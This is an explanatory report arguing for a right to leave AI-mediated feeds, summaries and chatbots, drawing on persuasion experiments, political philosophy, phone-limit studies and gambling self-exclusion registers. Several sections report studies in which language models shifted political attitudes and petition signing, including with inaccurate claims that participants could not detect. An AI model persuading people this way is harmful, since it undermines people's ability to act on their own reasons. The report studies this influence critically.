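# A human right to leave AI-mediated perception and information

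## What AI mediation is and what leaving it would mean

AI mediation occurs when an artificial intelligence system selects, summarises, generates or alters what reaches a person. It works through channels, which are the routes by which information arrives, such as a social media feed, a search page, a chat or smart glasses. A right to leave AI mediation would entitle a person to end an AI system's influence over one or more of these channels. Parts of such a right already exist in settings menus and a few laws, but they developed separately and for different reasons.

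An exit is an act of leaving AI mediation. Closing a chat window is an exit that lasts until the person reopens it. Other exits are precommitments, in which people restrict their later choices because they expect to choose badly in the moment. Gamblers do this through self-exclusion, for example by asking betting companies to refuse their bets for a year.

### Four kinds of mediation

Ranking is the kind of AI mediation that most people meet first in the morning, when a phone app puts some posts at the top of the feed and others too far down to be seen. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, the philosopher Joris Graff (2025) describes how large platforms do this, as far as leaks and public statements reveal it. Machine-learning models take in clicks, likes, cursor movements and the time a user spends on each post. In training, a model receives positive feedback when the user stays longer,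 interacts more or clicks an advertisement, and it adjusts to make those results more likely. Company rules, advertisers' preferences and human moderators then shape the final order.

When an AI system summarises or generates, it writes the text or makes the picture itself. A common example is the paragraph a search engine places above its links. When it converses, it also responds to what the user says. Someone might ask a chatbot whether a rent increase is fair, object to the reply, and get a new argument tailored to the objection. The least familiar kind of mediation alters what people see and hear, though some earphones already do this by suppressing traffic noise while letting a companion's voice through.

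The definition is broad enough to include spam filters, since they select what reaches a person. A complete exit would therefore bring back junk mail, which hardly anyone wants. In practice, people will want to leave one kind of mediation on one channel. Every exit is also limited by indirect influence, which comes through other people and which a person's own settings can't block. For example, a chatbot may have drafted a colleague's email, or a friend's opinion of a candidate may have begun in a chat with one.

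### How far AI moves opinion

Being able to leave AI mediation matters more if mediation changes people's views. The largest experiments on this concern conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports experiments in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations shifted agreement by an average of 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no such conversation, and by an estimated 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained among recontacted participants who had talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

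Views of candidates move less than views of issues. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support shifted by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that shift remained after a month. For comparison, a realistic estimate for political advertising is under one percentage point of vote choice. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told the news agency AFP (*Studies*, The Star, 2025) that about one in 25 Americans changed their stated vote, as did roughly one in ten people in parallel experiments in Canada and Poland, though he added that intentions are not votes.

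The newest large study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI moved attitudes 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Its advantage seems to come from how much it says. An unconstrained model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it.

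In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the same team asked participants to rate their attitudes again, and 2,782 did. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

For someone leaving AI mediation, how long its persuasive effect lasts matters more than how strong it is at first. Someone who has one persuasive conversation and then stops will probably lose most of the effect within a year. Someone who consults a chatbot every day may have the effect renewed before it fades. That case is closer to ordinary use, but no experiment here followed it. People may also act before the effect fades. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used short chats to persuade 14,779 participants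 to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so a person may act on a chat without being much convinced by it.

All of these people were taking part in a study, and those in the candidate experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes. Vargiu and Nai point out that in ordinary political life people can ignore a chatbot, and that rival messages compete with it. That is a fair doubt about conversations, which a person usually has to start, but it applies less to summaries, which appear unasked. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on disputed health topics, some with an AI summary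 that stressed benefits or harms. The summaries shifted attitudes towards their own slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a modest effect. The shift was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle.

Leaving a ranked feed may not undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one shifted towards more conservative positions. Nature Asia reports that moving the other way had little effect on users' views or on which accounts they followed. A plausible reason is that the ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in the chronological feed as well. Earlier experiments on Meta's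 platforms also found little change when researchers switched ranking off, but Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* (2026) notes that they could not rule out that the feed had already influenced users before the experiments began. Those results are therefore less reassuring about ranking than many readers thought.

### Power that nobody has abused

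Ranking can also serve purposes that most people would approve of. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking systems, four of them designed to reduce political polarisation, on 9,386 social media users and found a statistically significant effect on polarisation. If a platform adopted such a system and used its ranking for nothing else, would its users still have grounds for complaint?

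Republican political theory, which is unrelated to the US Republican Party, holds that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. Its best-known modern exponent, the philosopher Philip Pettit, says that one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes, but the slave's whole life depends on the master's mood, and the slave will probably flatter him to keep him in a good one. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies this to feeds and targeted advertising. A company that can change what its users see, without asking them or answering to them, has the same kind of power as the master, even while it does no harm. Hamilton accepts that recent research has dispelled some fears about feeds radicalising people, but holds that the argument survives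 because it never depended on actual harm.

One objection is that newspapers and television have always had this power. Hamilton agrees, and accepts that the argument applies to them too. That is consistent, but it means that domination gives no reason to single out AI. The better reason is that all readers of a newspaper get the same front page and can discuss it with each other, while nobody else sees a given person's feed.

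The objection that bears directly on exit is that users can simply quit. Hamilton replies that leaving is too burdensome, since avoiding Google's data gathering, for instance, would mean disconnecting almost entirely from the internet, even for work. Hamilton adds that people who leave still live under the politicians and laws that other people's feeds helped bring about. The first reply supports making exit easier. The second problem is harder to solve because one person's exit doesn't change it, which explains why Hamilton's remedies lean towards public institutions that can hold companies to account, alongside better controls for users.

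Pettit's account also applies to precommitments. Locking up an alcoholic's drinks cupboard is interference, but he may be grateful for it, and it protects a choice he wants to be able to make. Similarly, a block that a person asked for, on terms they set, is a poor example of domination, even if they later find it annoying.

### Acting on one's own reasons

Graff's argument starts from a smaller example, in which Alice is scrolling through a fictional social network one evening. She sees post after post of friends at parties and grows dissatisfied with her own evenings at home. Then she sees an advertisement for concert tickets and buys two. The ranking system had learned from past data that users like Alice click on advertisements like this after seeing posts like these.

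Standard accounts of manipulation require an intention, and Graff doubts that anyone can securely attribute one to the company that influenced her, to a particular employee or to the algorithm. Graff instead counts an influence as wrongful, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain, whatever the intention. This account follows the model of negligence, under which a landlord who exposes tenants to asbestos does wrong even if nobody can prove that it made a particular tenant ill.

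Autonomy, on this account, has at least two conditions. People must be able to act for reasons that actually support what they do, and their decisions must fit their wider commitments often enough. If Alice has resolved to spend her free evenings learning French, she can go to one concert instead without losing her autonomy, but if the feed diverts her evening after evening, she is no longer shaping that part of her life.

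Nys and Engelen, two other philosophers of manipulation, object that people rarely decide so well, because chance features of their surroundings constantly distort their choices. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, and that ranking systems target individual weaknesses in a way that daily life does not. This reply depends on how feeds affect people, and Graff gives illustrative examples but leaves the full evidence to later work.

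Some of that evidence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study of expert persuaders, which found that participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that the two were about equally associated with persuasion. A false claim is no reason to believe or do anything, so a person persuaded by one fails Graff's test without noticing. But a chatbot that supplies true and relevant facts improves a person's reasons, so Graff's argument gives no ground for objecting to it. The own-reasons argument therefore supports exit most strongly where a company tunes a system for clicks or where the system's output is unreliable. The domination argument also covers accurate and well-meant systems, but its drawback is that it covers a great deal else too.

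Neither argument leads directly to a right of exit, and both authors look mainly to regulation. A right of exit would add a way to leave without having to prove anything, such as which post caused the harm.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways that members or customers can respond when an organisation declines. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. People can leave without arguing their case or finding allies, and managers notice the lost revenue. Complaining takes effort and may fail, but managers learn from it what is wrong.

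Hirschman saw that exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) can each weaken the other. If the customers who care most about quality can easily leave, those who stay lose their best complainers. But voice carries more weight when the people using it could leave. For AI mediation, this suggests that a good exit would help even those who never use it, because a company has more reason to listen to users who can go. However, if the people most troubled by ranked feeds all leave, the feeds may get worse for everyone else.

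### What human rights law already protects

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects freedom of thought in Article 18 and the right to hold opinions without interference in Article 19. The Covenant lets states limit how people express opinions or practise a religion, but it allows no limits on thinking or holding an opinion. The European Convention on Human Rights contains similar guarantees. In a 1996 comment on the right to vote, the UN Human Rights Committee said voters should be able to form opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind".

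These words are strong, but courts have seldom had to decide when an influence on thought becomes an interference. The treaties bind states, so they apply to private platforms only through a state's duty to protect people from others. No United Nations human rights treaty names a right to leave AI mediation, and neither does the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. The convention comes closest, with a provision on telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* suggests that such notice is a weak substitute for a right to leave. In that experiment, almost 95 percent of the people who saw an AI label believed it, yet the messages persuaded them about as much as they persuaded people who saw a human label.

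Some scholars want a broader principle, cognitive liberty. In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), the law professor Nita Farahany describes it as self-determination over one's own brain and mental experience, an idea close to the neurorights laws that protect brain data. It would cover the choice to use such technology as well as the choice to refuse it. A right of exit would fit naturally within this principle, but cognitive liberty remains a proposal, with little detail about how anyone would leave.

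### Five questions for any exit

A settings menu can make an exit from AI mediation look complete when very little has changed. For example, a man who turns off the AI summaries in his search engine may still read an AI-ranked feed.

Coverage is the share of the relevant channels that an exit closes. The man's exit closes only part of one channel. It removes the search summary, but software still ranks the links, and his feed is unchanged. Enforcement concerns who or what keeps the exit in place and how easily either side can undo it. Here the search company provides the switch and could move or remove it in the next update, and the man can reverse his choice in seconds on a busy day.

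Uptake is the share of people offered an exit who use it, so it applies only to a population. An exit that one user in a thousand finds may serve that user well and still do nothing for public opinion. People who leave may lose contacts, news, convenience or access to a service. A user who now has to open and read pages himself loses a few minutes a day. He may have kept his feed because giving it up might mean losing touch with old friends. Companies can also design interfaces that make leaving harder than staying, a practice called obstructive design or, more commonly, dark patterns.

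Lasting influence is what remains in a person's beliefs, habits or contacts after they leave. Turning off the summaries does not undo the opinions he formed while reading them. If those opinions behave like the ones in the conversation experiments, most of the summaries' effect on them will fade within the year. If he switches his feed to chronological order, he will still be following the accounts that the ranking led him to follow.

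## Limits people set on their own phones

Almost every smartphone comes with a tool for limiting phone use, such as Apple's Screen Time or Google's Digital Wellbeing. The owner sets a daily allowance for an app, and the phone blocks the app when the allowance runs out. Most of these tools let the owner override the block immediately. Such a limit is a small exit from AI mediation because it ends a feed's influence for the rest of the day, but the feed works as before during the allowance. Some people pay for stricter tools.

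### Why anyone would pay for a lock

A lock takes away an option, so it could only hurt people who always did what they judged best. Economists use present bias to explain why people want locks. Present bias is a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In the usual model, a person counts immediate benefits and drawbacks in full and multiplies all later ones by a number below 1, written as β (beta).

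Suppose an evening of scrolling gives someone 6 units of pleasure at the time and 8 units of tiredness the next day, and that their β is 0.6. During the evening, they discount only the tiredness, which feels like 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. That is less than 6, so they scroll. A day earlier, both the pleasure and the tiredness lie in the future, so they discount both. The pleasure then feels like 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, which is less than 4.8, so they would like the phone to block the scrolling.

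Only people who see this reversal coming, whom economists call sophisticated, will want a lock. A naive person expects to weigh 6 against the full 8 in the evening, and so to put the phone down without help. Laibson (2018), who helped develop the model, noted in a lecture that naive people prefer freedom and would never bind themselves unless they got something in return. This is a problem for any exit that people have to ask for, because some of those who need it most will see no reason to ask.

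Someone who partly foresees the problem can end up worse off than someone who foresees it fully or not at all. A tool might charge a penalty the next day instead of locking the phone. To stop the person in the example, the penalty must be more than 2, because 0.6 times tomorrow's total cost exceeds 6 only if that cost exceeds 10. But if the person believes their β is 0.7, a penalty of 1 looks sufficient, since 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. That evening, their actual β of 0.6 gives 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, which is less than 6, so they scroll anyway and incur the penalty as well.

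### The Digital Addiction experiment

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested these ideas on about 2,000 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. They recruited people through Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't mention phone use, and asked them to install Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The 1,933 people in the final analysis had been spending an average of 153 minutes a day on these, nearly half of their phone time.

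The researchers let a randomly chosen 60 percent of participants set a daily limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. When an app reached its limit, Phone Dashboard closed it. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people could extend the limit immediately, after a wait of two, five or 20 minutes, or not at all.

Setting limits was optional and brought no reward, yet 89 percent of this group set limits tight enough to restrict their usual use. In the last three weeks of the study, after the surveys had ended, 78 percent still had such limits. Over 12 weeks, the group used the six kinds of app for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, or 16 percent less. The reduction was still 19 minutes a day in the final week, so novelty can't explain much of it.

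Applied to people's earlier habits, the limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day. They saved less than that, mainly because people extended them. About half of the time they did save, 12 minutes a day, went to other apps on the same phone, where people had been less likely to set limits. If one of those apps also ranks what it shows, its user has moved to another ranked feed.

Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, and 58 percent would give up at least something. Such figures are open to doubt because people may accept a commitment for reasons that have little to do with self-control. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people, Carrera, Royer and colleagues found that people took up commitment contracts partly because they valued them carelessly or held mistaken beliefs. Allcott and colleagues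 reply that gym-goers made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract, whereas their own participants set and kept limits for 12 weeks. This is a good answer, because anyone who had misunderstood the limits had plenty of time to find out and remove them. The people who set tighter limits also tended to be those who had said they wanted to use their phones less.

A second, separately randomised treatment offered a quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six kinds of app over three weeks. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. After the payments stopped, their use stayed 19 minutes a day below the control group's for three weeks and 12 minutes below it for the next three.

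The researchers read this as habit formation, which their model describes with a stock of past use:

s(t+1) = ρ × (s(t) + x(t))

Here x(t) is use in the current period, s(t) is the habit left over from earlier periods, and ρ (rho), a number that is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much carries over. A stronger habit makes the next period's use more attractive. Instead of using β, the model gives each unit of use an extra payoff that people feel only in the moment. This approach leads to similar predictions and is easier to estimate.

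The study's best-known result, that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use, comes from combining the two treatments. The limits alone reduced use by 22 minutes a day, which the researchers treated as the whole direct effect of temptation. This was a cautious choice because people extended many of their limits. But giving in today also strengthens tomorrow's habit. When the researchers modeled this effect until use stabilized, removing temptation cut use by 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent. The experiment directly measured less than half of that reduction, and the rest depends on assumptions such as habits fading at a constant rate.

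Without limits or payments, participants underestimated their use in the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, although the researchers had just told them their recent average and offered money for accurate predictions. With the limits, people reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep over the phone, but the gain in overall well-being was too small to distinguish from zero.

In their June 2026 policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song keep the 31 percent estimate but put more weight on how much people differ. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The economists conclude that tools people choose for themselves suit the problem better than uniform restrictions. They also point out that people can use a product more than they would like and still benefit greatly from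 it. By their estimate, overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year, while individual platforms give their users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in benefits. Most of these users would presumably rather spend less time on the platforms than give them up.

Most phones and large platforms already offer time limits, but few people use them, in part because companies put them deep in settings menus. In the experiment, a survey walked each person through setting limits that matched the amount of use they had said they wanted, and nearly nine in ten ended up with a binding limit. The brief suggests that governments could require companies to prompt users regularly, or to start everyone with a default limit that they can change or turn off. A phone maker's prompt would probably work less well than the survey, since the participants had volunteered to let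 researchers monitor their phones. Even so, the contrast suggests that low use of an exit is poor evidence that people don't want it.

Allcott and colleagues also separate addictive features from merely engaging ones. Both kinds increase the time people spend, but an addictive feature is one that users would refuse if they chose in advance. By this standard, autoplay could be addictive for one person and a convenience for another. Regulators could use this standard because researchers can measure it by asking people today which features they want next week. The brief calls for more research on the distinction. Its own evidence is dated in one respect, because short videos have become far more popular since 2020.

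### Two weeks without mobile internet

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) tested a much stricter restriction than a time limit, which leaves most of the phone working. They asked 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada to use an app called Freedom to block all internet access on their phones, including over Wi-Fi, for two weeks. Calls and text messages still worked, and participants could go online on a computer. One group began at once and the other two weeks later, so that the second group could serve as a comparison for the first.

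All 467 participants had agreed to the block, but only 266 of them, or 57 percent, set it up. About a quarter of all participants, 119 people, met the researchers' standard of keeping it active for at least 10 of the 14 days. Yet at the start, 83 percent had rated their motivation to use their phones less at 5 or more out of 7. Their payment did not depend on keeping the block.

In the group that began at once, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Two weeks after the block ended, it had risen to 265 minutes, so about two thirds of the reduction was gone. The remaining third may be a habit effect like the one in the payment experiment, but two weeks is too short to tell whether it would have lasted.

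The psychological effects were larger than those of the time limits. Well-being improved by 0.46 standard deviations of the change between the two surveys, and an index of mental health by 0.57. Performance improved by 0.24 on a computer test of sustained attention, in which people press a key when they see a picture of a city and hold back when they see a mountain. These averages include people who completed the surveys but did not keep the block. During the block, participants reported spending more time with others in person, exercising and being outdoors, which may explain part of the gains in well-being and mental health.

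Castelo and colleagues note that the effect on depression was larger than the average effect of antidepressants, but warn that the two kinds of study involve very different people. The comparison is also loose because drug trials usually compare the drug with a placebo, whereas these participants knew that their phones had lost the internet and that the study was about smartphones and well-being. Expecting to improve is less likely to raise scores on the attention test, so its smaller result is more trustworthy. Ninety-one percent of people improved on at least one of the three measures, but many would have done so by chance, since roughly half of the group without a block also improved on each measure during the first two weeks.

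For someone who wants to leave AI mediation, the block removes ranked feeds and chatbots from one device, but it also removes useful tools such as maps and train times. Because all of these disappear together, the results don't show how much of the benefit came from escaping the feeds. The benefits may also last longer when people cut down instead of stopping. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial that asked some people to give up their smartphones for a week and others to use them for an hour less each day. Both groups felt better, but four months later the benefits were stronger and steadier among those who had only cut down. The trial relied on people's own reports of their phone use, which are often inaccurate.

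### Commitments that people break

Those who dropped the internet block lost little. But commitments that involve money can leave people worse off than if they had never made them. For *Appointments* (2021), Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues recruited 1,232 men at high risk of HIV from bars and nightclubs in Zomba, Malawi. HIV tests in the city were free, but many men put them off. The researchers offered some of the men a commitment device. A man could stake $1.38, about 80 percent of the country's average daily output per person, and get it back only if he went to a testing clinic.

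About half of the men wanted the device, which suggests that they knew they might procrastinate. But 59 percent of those who received it never went, so they lost their money. Offering the device raised the share of men who took a test by 8 percentage points, from 11 percent in the control group. Offering an ordinary appointment, with a reminder call two days before and no penalty for missing it, raised it by 16 points. Derksen and colleagues think that appointments worked because they reminded men to go and because clinic staff would be expecting the men. In the average study of financial commitments to healthier behaviour, 65 percent of people forfeit their money.

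Savings accounts show the same pattern. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports on a field experiment in which a rural bank in the Philippines offered some of its low-income customers an account with fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits. The customers chose their own penalty for failing to keep up. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, the bank closed an account once its owner was three deposits behind and gave the penalty to charity. Of the people offered the account, 27 percent took it, and 55 percent of those defaulted, losing roughly a day's wage.

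By their target dates, people offered the account had saved an average of 429 pesos (about $10) more than the control group. But that average combines people who completed their plans with people who didn't, most of whom stopped right after opening the account. Bad luck would have made people stop at various times, so John suspects that many customers chose penalties too small to hold them, like the person who overestimated their β. Survey measures of self-knowledge fit this explanation. Customers who were more aware of their own inconsistency were less likely to take the account, and those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

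A penalty discourages the tempting choice, but people can misjudge how large it needs to be. A phone lock, like a limit on gambling losses, removes the choice, so keeping the commitment takes no further effort while the lock holds. People can still fail by getting around the lock, for example by picking up a laptop, or by never installing it, as 43 percent of the participants in the internet study did. They lose less this way than by forfeiting a stake, but the lock works only as long as its owner is willing to leave it in place. The success of appointments suggests that other people could help owners keep their locks on. NUGU, an experimental phone tool, lets users share their progress with friends and receive encouragement.

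### How strict a tool should be

*Self-Control in Cyberspace* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 367 apps and browser extensions meant to help people control their own device use. Some block apps or websites, others hide distracting parts of a page, such as Facebook's news feed, and one, Forest, rewards self-control with a growing virtual tree.

Tools for limiting phone use are hard to design because people tend to give up the ones that work well. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes how users tap "Ignore Limit" and carry on if a tool is too weak, but get annoyed and delete it if it is so strict that it blocks things they need. People using HabitLab, a browser extension that offers harder and easier obstacles, tended to start with the hard ones and drift towards the easy ones, while still hoping to go back to the hard ones.

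A short delay may avoid much of this conflict. The app One Sec makes people wait briefly when they open another app and offers them the choice to cancel. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reports that in a field experiment with 280 people, One Sec reduced app openings by 57 percent over six weeks, although time spent may have fallen by less. Present bias explains why waiting could help. If the delay is long enough for scrolling to count as a later pleasure, the value of scrolling in the earlier example drops from 6 to 3.6, and the person chooses as they would have the day before. Someone who needs the app can still wait. Nobody yet knows how long the delay should be, but Allcott and colleagues are comparing the groups in their experiment that had to wait different lengths of time.

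All of these tools address time spent, which often isn't the problem. Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users and collected 817 changes they wanted to make. Of these, 37 percent were about reducing time, while 51 percent concerned what people watched, such as more educational videos or fewer recommended ones. The tools built into phones could help with only about 40 percent of the changes. This is a serious gap for AI mediation, because a person with a 30-minute limit on YouTube still spends those 30 minutes with whatever the ranking system puts first.

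The researchers then built SwitchTube, an app for watching YouTube videos, and tested it on 46 people who wanted to change their habits. In one version, recommendations filled the home page and the next video started automatically. A second version opened on a search box, with recommendations hidden and no autoplay. The third let people switch between the two whenever they liked. Each person used each version for a week.

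People watched a median of six videos from the home page in the recommendation version and one in the search version. They spent a median of 145 minutes a week watching with search and 117 with recommendations, yet they felt more in control with search and said it served their goals better. They gave the switchable version the highest ratings, but only its lead over the search version in satisfaction was statistically significant.

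Those ratings are somewhat biased in the switch's favour. Everyone used it last, after getting to know both of its modes, and the researchers had made the recommendation version worse than YouTube by adding the word "viral" to every search. Its recommendations were also not personalised, so they were probably less tempting than real ones. How people used the switch is more informative than the ratings, as many searched for a particular video first and turned on recommendations only after they had found it. Lukoff and colleagues think the switch worked because the tempting videos did not appear until someone asked for them, which left less to resist. The strict theory of precommitment implies that it should hardly work, since users can reverse it at any moment. Lukoff and colleagues' explanation is a reason to prefer exits that remove one kind of mediation and keep the rest of the service,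 as Firefox's switch for its AI features does, over limits on the whole app.

Newer tools use AI to try to limit distractions more precisely. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025) argues that fixed rules frustrate people because they block a whole app or website whatever the person is doing there. It presents an assistant that asks what the user intends to do, monitors the screen and steps in when the activity doesn't match. Such an assistant could distinguish a lesson about tax returns from a string of comedy clips on the same site. Because it has to judge what counts as a distraction, someone who uses it to escape a feed replaces one kind of AI mediation with another, though the new one works towards a goal they set themselves.

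## Gambling self-exclusion registers and loss limits

Gambling self-exclusion is harder to undo than the limits people set on their own phones, because someone else controls it. In several countries, a person can join a national register, and every licensed gambling company it covers must then turn them away until the exclusion ends.

Older self-exclusion schemes covered a single casino or website. They worked badly online, where people who had excluded themselves from one site could open an account with another the same evening. A national register lets people exclude themselves from most of a country's licensed gambling operators with one request, which makes it the nearest existing model for leaving many AI services at once.

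### From sign-up to expiry

Australia's register, BetStop, opened in August 2023 and covers online and telephone betting. *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* (Eccles, 2025) describes how people join. They give an email address, phone number, name, date of birth and home address. The operator sends a code to the phone and checks the name, date of birth and address against an official document such as a passport. More than half of users finish in under five minutes. Speed matters because many people sign up in a crisis, and a long form would give them time to change their minds.

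The person then chooses an exclusion period, from three months to a lifetime. Betting companies must close the person's accounts and pay out any balance. Until the exclusion ends, they may not open a new account for that person, take their bets or send them marketing.

To find out who has self-excluded, a company sends its customers' details to the register, which returns any matches. Each check takes 2.5 milliseconds on average. Sweden's register, Spelpaus, runs a similar check whenever someone tries to log in to a licensed site (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023, *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*). Some Australian companies would rather be sent the name of each person who joins the register. Eccles rejected this because close to 200 companies, many of them small, would then hold a list of people trying to stop gambling, and nobody could keep the list private.

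Two weeks before an exclusion ends, BetStop's operator emails the person. Some of the people Eccles consulted worried that a reminder might tempt gamblers back. Eccles kept the reminder because more than 4,000 people have extended their exclusions, and about 5,800 others have signed up again after one ended. People who go back to betting have to open a new account, because companies aren't allowed to reopen the old one.

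### Four registers compared

The Swedish, British, Australian and German registers differ in how long they exclude people and how much gambling they cover. *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* (Tjernberg, Helgesson and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of Swedish users. *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* (Meyer, 2025) analyses official data from the German register, OASIS. The British count comes from Gamstop (2026), which runs the British register, and the Australian count comes from *BetStop* (2026), a statistics page of the Australian Communications and Media Authority, which regulates online gambling.

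| Register | Length of exclusion | Gambling covered | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelpaus (Sweden) | 1, 3, 6 or 12 months; the 12-month option continues until the person ends it | Nearly all licensed gambling, online and in person, but not lottery tickets from shops | About 110,000 people |
| Gamstop (Britain) | 6 months to 5 years | Online gambling | 614,738 people in mid-2026 |
| BetStop (Australia) | 3 months to a lifetime | Online and telephone betting | 40,160 people on 30 June 2026 |
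| OASIS (Germany) | At least 3 months; most exclusions have no end date | Nearly all licensed gambling, online and in person | 303,876 exclusion requests in 2024 |

Many people choose a long exclusion. More than half of Gamstop's users are on the five-year maximum, and 38 percent of the 65,430 people who had registered with BetStop by June 2026 chose a lifetime exclusion. Younger people are more likely to choose a short one. Among Gamstop's newest users under 25, 38 percent took the six-month minimum. German betting and casino sites also have a "panic button" that shuts a player out for 24 hours. Players pressed it 546,213 times in 2024.

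Swedish users cannot cancel their self-exclusion early. Australians can cancel after three months if they discuss it with a counsellor, psychologist or doctor, sign a declaration that they did, and wait seven days. About 2 percent have cancelled early. But people who have been on the register before can skip the three months, and the regulator told Eccles that repeatedly joining and leaving has caused significant harm.

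About 1 percent of Sweden's population uses Spelpaus, and Meyer puts the excluded share of Germans at 0.36 percent. Uptake among people with gambling problems is more informative. Håkansson and Komzia surveyed 1,505 people who had gambled in the past year. Of the 198 who scored as problem gamblers, 75 had used Spelpaus, which is more than a third and high for a voluntary exit. Uptake is lower in Germany, where about 1.38 million people show signs of gambling disorder. Even if each exclusion covered a different one of these people, OASIS would reach only 22 percent of them.

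### How often people get around an exclusion

In a 2020 Swedish survey, 38 percent of people who had self-excluded said they had gambled during the exclusion. In a similar survey in 2022, 49 percent said so. SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* reports an independent evaluation in which about 8 percent of users of Gamstop, the British register, had bet with unlicensed operators. These figures measure different behaviour in different groups, so the lower British figure doesn't show that Gamstop is better at keeping people from gambling.

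Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020), in *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, surveyed people who had gambled online at least ten times in the past year. Sixty-five of them had used Spelpaus, and 25 of those had gambled anyway. But the survey counted gambling of any kind, including offline lotteries, which nine of the 25 had played. Spelpaus doesn't cover lottery tickets sold in shops, so buying one doesn't bypass the exclusion. The British figure leaves out such purchases, as well as bets placed through a friend's account.

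The 2022 survey included anyone who had gambled at least once in the past year, and 65 of the 133 self-excluders who answered the question had gambled while excluded. With groups this small, the rise from 38 to 49 percent could easily be chance. People in 2022 had also had two more years in which to gamble while excluded. Both surveys probably overstate the share of self-excluders who do so, because they recruited only people who had gambled in the past year. This left out anyone who had joined Spelpaus and then stopped gambling for more than a year.

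The 2022 paper also reports that 82 percent of those who breached their exclusion, or 40 people, had used online casinos. But 40 is only 62 percent of the 65 who breached. The percentages for the different types of gambling fit a total of about 49 people, perhaps because some didn't say what they had played.

The highest Swedish rate of gambling despite self-exclusion comes from a clinic. In *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling*, Håkansson and Åkesson (2022) examined the records of people who sought treatment in 2021 and found that 41 of 60 self-excluded patients had gambled while excluded. Twenty-eight of the 41 had used unlicensed websites, and nine had used another person's identity or an unlicensed venue. The rate among all self-excluded people is presumably lower, because exclusion had not been enough for these patients.

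The fairest comparison with Britain's 8 percent is the 25 percent from a survey by the Swedish gambling regulator, which also asked about unlicensed operators. Tjernberg and colleagues cite this survey but wrongly describe the 38 and 49 percent figures as unlicensed gambling too. The threefold gap may reflect a real difference between the countries or differences in how the surveys recruited participants.

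How people get around a register depends on its design. Spelpaus blocks the login at every licensed site, so most of the serious breaches happen on foreign sites that don't check the register. A Swedish user told Tjernberg and colleagues that it gives "a little bit of a false sense of security". Some unlicensed casinos aimed at British players advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop".

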